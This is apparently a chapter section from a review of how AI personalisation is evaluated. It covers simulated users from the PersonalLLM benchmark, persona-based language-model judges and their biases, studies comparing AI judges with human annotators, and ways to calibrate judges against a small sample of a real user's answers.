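*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark behind several of the tests on artificial new users described earlier. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight replies from strong chatbots of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All eight replies should be good, so people would probably disagree about which is best. Ten existing reward models score every reply, and each simulated user is a weighted blend of the ten. As in LoRe, a user's weights are never negative and add up to 1.

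A program draws each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how much users differ. When α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and when α is large, all users' weights are close to the same average.

Among 1,000 such users, one reply won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts. When one reward model instead received 1,000 written descriptions of people's age, job and background, one reply won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. The descriptions therefore produced much less disagreement than random weights did.

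Zollo and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot can learn about a new user from similar ones. Each of 1,000 new users had five past prompts, chosen at random, with their favourite and least favourite replies. The method had three steps:

- It represented each user by the average difference between their favourite and least favourite replies, after converting the texts into lists of numbers.
- It found the 20 most similar users in a database of 10,000, each with 50 past prompts.
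- From those 20 histories it took the three prompts most like the new one, and showed a small chatbot the replies that the similar users had liked best.

The resulting replies scored slightly higher on the new user's own formula than replies based on that user's five prompts. But the method could choose its examples from about 1,000 past prompts instead of five, so some of the gain may have come from more relevant examples. A comparison with 20 randomly chosen users would show how much of the gain came from using people with similar tastes.

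Another of their experiments shows why such comparisons matter. The researchers gave the chatbot a user's least favourite replies, labelled as favourites. It still scored higher than it did without examples, presumably because stronger chatbots had written all the replies. A higher score from a simulated user can therefore reflect better writing in general, even when the user formula is personal.

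### What a simulated user can test

Simulated users can show whether a method recovers a preference whose form is known. If the method can't learn the taste of a simulated user who never makes mistakes or changes her mind, it is unlikely to do better with a real one.

Researchers can also change a simulated user's preferences in small, precise steps, which they couldn't do with a real person. *The Missing Coefficients* describes a method that uses someone's choices to decide how to blend specialised copies of one chatbot. In one experiment, each simulated reader was a set of weights on qualities of a story. The "literary" reader gave elegant prose a weight of 30%, while the "genre" reader gave engagement 35%. As the researchers shifted the weights used to generate feedback from literary to genre in steps of about 17%, the blended chatbot's stories won less often with the literary reader and,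 overall, more often with the genre reader.

A success is weaker evidence about real people, because their preferences may not have the form that the simulation assumes. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user applies weights to the scores of ten reward models, and no weight can be negative. If all ten models score letter a above letter b, every simulated user must therefore prefer a. A real person like Ana might still prefer b because it is blunt. She might also want to be blunt with her landlord and tactful with her sister, whereas a simulated user applies the same ten weights to everything.

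The simulated users are also never tempted by a worse reply and never regret a choice. They always pick the reply with the highest score, and that score is the only measure of how well a reply serves them. In the theory section's notation, b is zero for every reply. Even a perfect result would therefore not show how well a method works when users' choices differ from what satisfies them.

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people, using OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to opinion polls. On a scale where 1 means that the two populations gave each answer equally often, the simulated users scored 0.839, slightly higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. For Black Americans, for example, the simulated users scored 0.833 and ada, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.823. The measure also compares only the populations' overall answers to each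 question separately. If 60% of Americans and 60% of simulated users support each of two policies, the match is perfect, even if Americans who support one policy are more likely to support the other and simulated users are not.

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users are a "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test whether computers can distinguish 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a computer to do that, but methods that improved on ImageNet also improved on practical tasks. The analogy is reasonable for developing methods but weaker for validation, because ImageNet's photographs showed real dogs, while the benchmark's users are simulated.

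A simulation can also make a method look more accurate than it is by sharing the method's assumptions. The method in *The Missing Coefficients* gives a 90% interval for each of a user's weights, after scaling them for how consistently the user chooses. When the researchers drew simulated users from the distribution that the method assumes, the intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. But intervals based on no comparisons did so 89.8% of the time and were slightly narrower, so the intervals were accurate mainly because the simulated users matched the method's assumptions. When the researchers set the method to assume more evenly spread weights than the users had, the intervals contained the true value between 72% and 84% of the time, depending on the task and the amount of feedback.

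### Language models that judge as someone else

A written description can specify a taste that no formula captures. For its main experiments, *The Missing Coefficients* gave language models short descriptions of people and had them choose between replies. One described an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent conclusion of a radiology report first and as briefly as possible, and another described a ward clinician who minds omissions more than length.

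These judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so they should nearly always repeat their verdict when they see the same two replies in the same order. This makes them more reliable than Ana, but a judge that always picked the first reply would be just as reliable.

The researchers therefore showed the judge every pair in both orders, and kept a verdict as feedback only if the judge chose the same reply both times. This removes choices that depend on position, but also many of the close calls a real user would have to make. As a result, 100 of the remaining comparisons give a method clearer feedback than 100 of Ana's ordinary picks would.

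With 100 comparisons per persona, the judges preferred the personalised blend to an equal blend of all the specialised copies in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Decided cases exclude ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the two outputs was swapped, which can make a large difference to the win rate. In a small check with a human judge, one personalised model had 44 wins, 8 losses and 48 ties against the equal blend. It won 85% of decided cases but only 44% of all comparisons.

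The same language model, given the same description, provided the feedback and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn one model's prediction of what an emergency doctor wants, which might differ from what emergency doctors actually want. For the stories, the advantage persisted when gpt-oss-20b was the judge. That judge was not fully independent, because it had also scored 11 of the 16 qualities on which the researchers trained the specialised copies.

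In the human check, one of the researchers chose between captions according to two of the descriptions. One called for captions that a six-year-old could read aloud, and the other for the polished prose of a photography magazine. In each role, the researcher preferred the model trained on feedback given in that role, by 89 to 5 and 93 to 3. The model names were hidden, but the researcher knew the hypothesis. The results show that the method can learn from human choices as well as artificial ones, but these choices followed written instructions rather than the researcher's own taste in captions.

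An earlier study, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), compared persona judges with the people they were supposed to represent. Four language models were given descriptions of real people and asked which of two responses each person had preferred or given. GPT-4, the best of the four on average, was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on OpinionQA. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but there one of the responses openly stated something from the description, which made the task closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a preference.

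Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to "persona sparsity", meaning that a description often leaves out what matters for the question. A judge who knows that someone is a doctor, for example, still knows little about what they like to drink. Better language models can't entirely solve this problem, because even an excellent judge has to guess if nothing in Ana's profile indicates how she wants to address her sister.

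### What changed with real conversations

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) make the most direct recent comparison of artificial and human data. They gathered 550 conversations by 50 real users from existing datasets and divided personalisation into three steps: inferring facts about the user, deciding which of them matter for a new prompt, and using those facts to write a better reply. Three people recruited on Prolific judged the results of each step.

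The real conversations came from WildChat, a public log of chats with ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues treated all conversations from one internet address as one user, so a family sharing a connection could appear as a single person with mixed interests.

For the first step, a language model extracted facts from the conversations of 47 WildChat users and 30 artificial users. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts to be doubtful or wrong when they came from real conversations. In just over half of the doubtful or wrong cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, it had treated the content of a task as information about the user. For example, when one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

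The annotators could judge only whether the conversation supported each fact, so the user may really have been learning French. But an assistant that treats such guesses as knowledge will sometimes personalise its responses using false information about the user.

In the second step, three annotators and five language models decided which facts should affect the reply to a new prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.43 between annotators and 0.60 between models, but only 0.30 between models and annotators. Developers who saw five models agree might therefore conclude that the models were right when they had all made the same error.

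The published accuracy figures imply that the annotators' majority marked about 18% of the test cases as relevant. Always answering "irrelevant" would therefore have been right 82% of the time, while the best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 72% of the time. The instructions may explain part of the gap. They defined a fact as relevant if it would affect the reply in any way, and the models may have followed this broad definition more literally than the annotators did. Even so, an assistant would be tiresome if it mentioned half of what it knew about Ana in every letter.

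The third step used only facts that most annotators had called relevant. Each of the five models wrote personalised replies, and the annotators compared these with generic ones on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and higher ratings favoured personalisation. They judged 54.6% of the personalised replies to be equal to or worse than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so personalisation seems to have helped slightly overall. People who judged replies to their own questions were also almost evenly divided on whether memories improved the replies.

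The models then judged the same replies.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

All five judges overestimated the benefit of personalisation. Llama overestimated it most, although its ratings correlated most strongly with the annotators'. A judge can therefore rank replies relatively well and still be very misleading about whether personalisation is worthwhile.

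One cause was that several models gave higher ratings to replies that mentioned a fact about the user, such as a reply that begins "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continues as it would for anybody. The annotators hardly cared about such mentions. The models that wrote these phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction, marking down replies that explicitly mentioned facts about the user by 0.39 points. Only 5% of its own replies did so.

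Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3. The set contained just 367 rated combinations of a reply and a fact, so more data might help. The annotators' ratings also correlated with one another at only 0.33. A fourth person who agreed with the three to the same extent would give ratings that correlated at about 0.44 with their average. The best AI judge was therefore not much worse than another stranger would have been.

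But the annotators did not know the users either. They read a fact about a user and said which reply they preferred given that fact. The real users never saw the personalised replies, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the users themselves should ideally be the judges. Their study is strong evidence that AI judges differ from people asked to imagine a user, but only indirect evidence about what the users would have wanted.

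### Judges that abstain and judges that people correct

Defenders of AI judges can point out that the practical alternative is often a human judge who doesn't know the user and does no better. On 300 OpinionQA questions, Dong and colleagues had three people predict each respondent's answer from the same description that GPT-4 received. Their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

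A judge may also be useful if it answers only when it is sure. Dong and colleagues asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100 and used 80 as the threshold for confidence. GPT-4 was confident on 12% of PRISM pairs and 16% of OpinionQA questions, and it judged roughly 90% and 80% of these correctly. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, was no more accurate when it was confident, so developers have to test this ability in each judge. They also report that GPT-4 was more accurate than people when both were confident (79% against 71%), but these figures come from only 48 and 42 cases, too few to establish a difference.

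The value of letting a judge abstain depends on which cases it keeps. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the OpinionQA descriptions except religion, GPT-4 was confident about only 10 of some 3,000 questions, which suggests that its certainty had depended on knowing about the person. On PRISM, however, the same change reduced the confident cases only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right in 88% of them. They explain that one PRISM reply was often clearly better whoever was asking. A judge that abstains on the other pairs would be accurate, but it would mostly be testing general quality. It would skip the pairs on which reasonable people differ, which are the ones Ana's developers need help with.

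The other remedy is to calibrate the judge on a small sample of human answers. This worked well for the first two steps in *Re-Centering Humans*. A small classifier trained on the annotators' verdicts detected 93% of the unsupported facts, with fewer false alarms than the language models that detected a similar share. In a trial with 250 facts, sending the facts it flagged back for revision raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%. For relevance, training on human labels raised a small model's accuracy from 53% to 87%, better than always answering "irrelevant".

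Developers can also correct an AI judge's average without retraining the judge. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 pairs of drafts and predicts that Ana would prefer the personalised one in 70% of them. The developers ask Ana about 100 of these pairs, chosen at random. The judge picks the personalised draft 74 times and Ana picks it 55 times, so the judge overstates her preference for the personalised drafts by 19 percentage points. Subtracting this from 70% gives an estimate of 51%. This is lower than the 55% from Ana's answers alone because the judge's verdicts on the other 9,900 pairs show that the sample was slightly more favourable to personalisation than usual.

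How much they contribute depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and Ana's. If the correlation is ρ, the best correction of this kind reduces the number of answers needed from her by a fraction ρ². In the experiment on Ana's letters, detecting a small difference between two models took about 700 later ratings for each. A judge whose scores correlated with those ratings at 0.38, the highest value Zhang and colleagues found, would reduce this to about 600, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to about 250.

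The correction also fits the judge to Ana's answers to whichever question she was asked. If she picks drafts on first reading, a well-calibrated judge will predict her first impressions, including those she later regrets. To estimate her satisfaction, developers would have to calibrate the judge on ratings she gives after the landlord has answered. None of these studies had such ratings, so they don't show how strongly an AI judge's scores would correlate with them.
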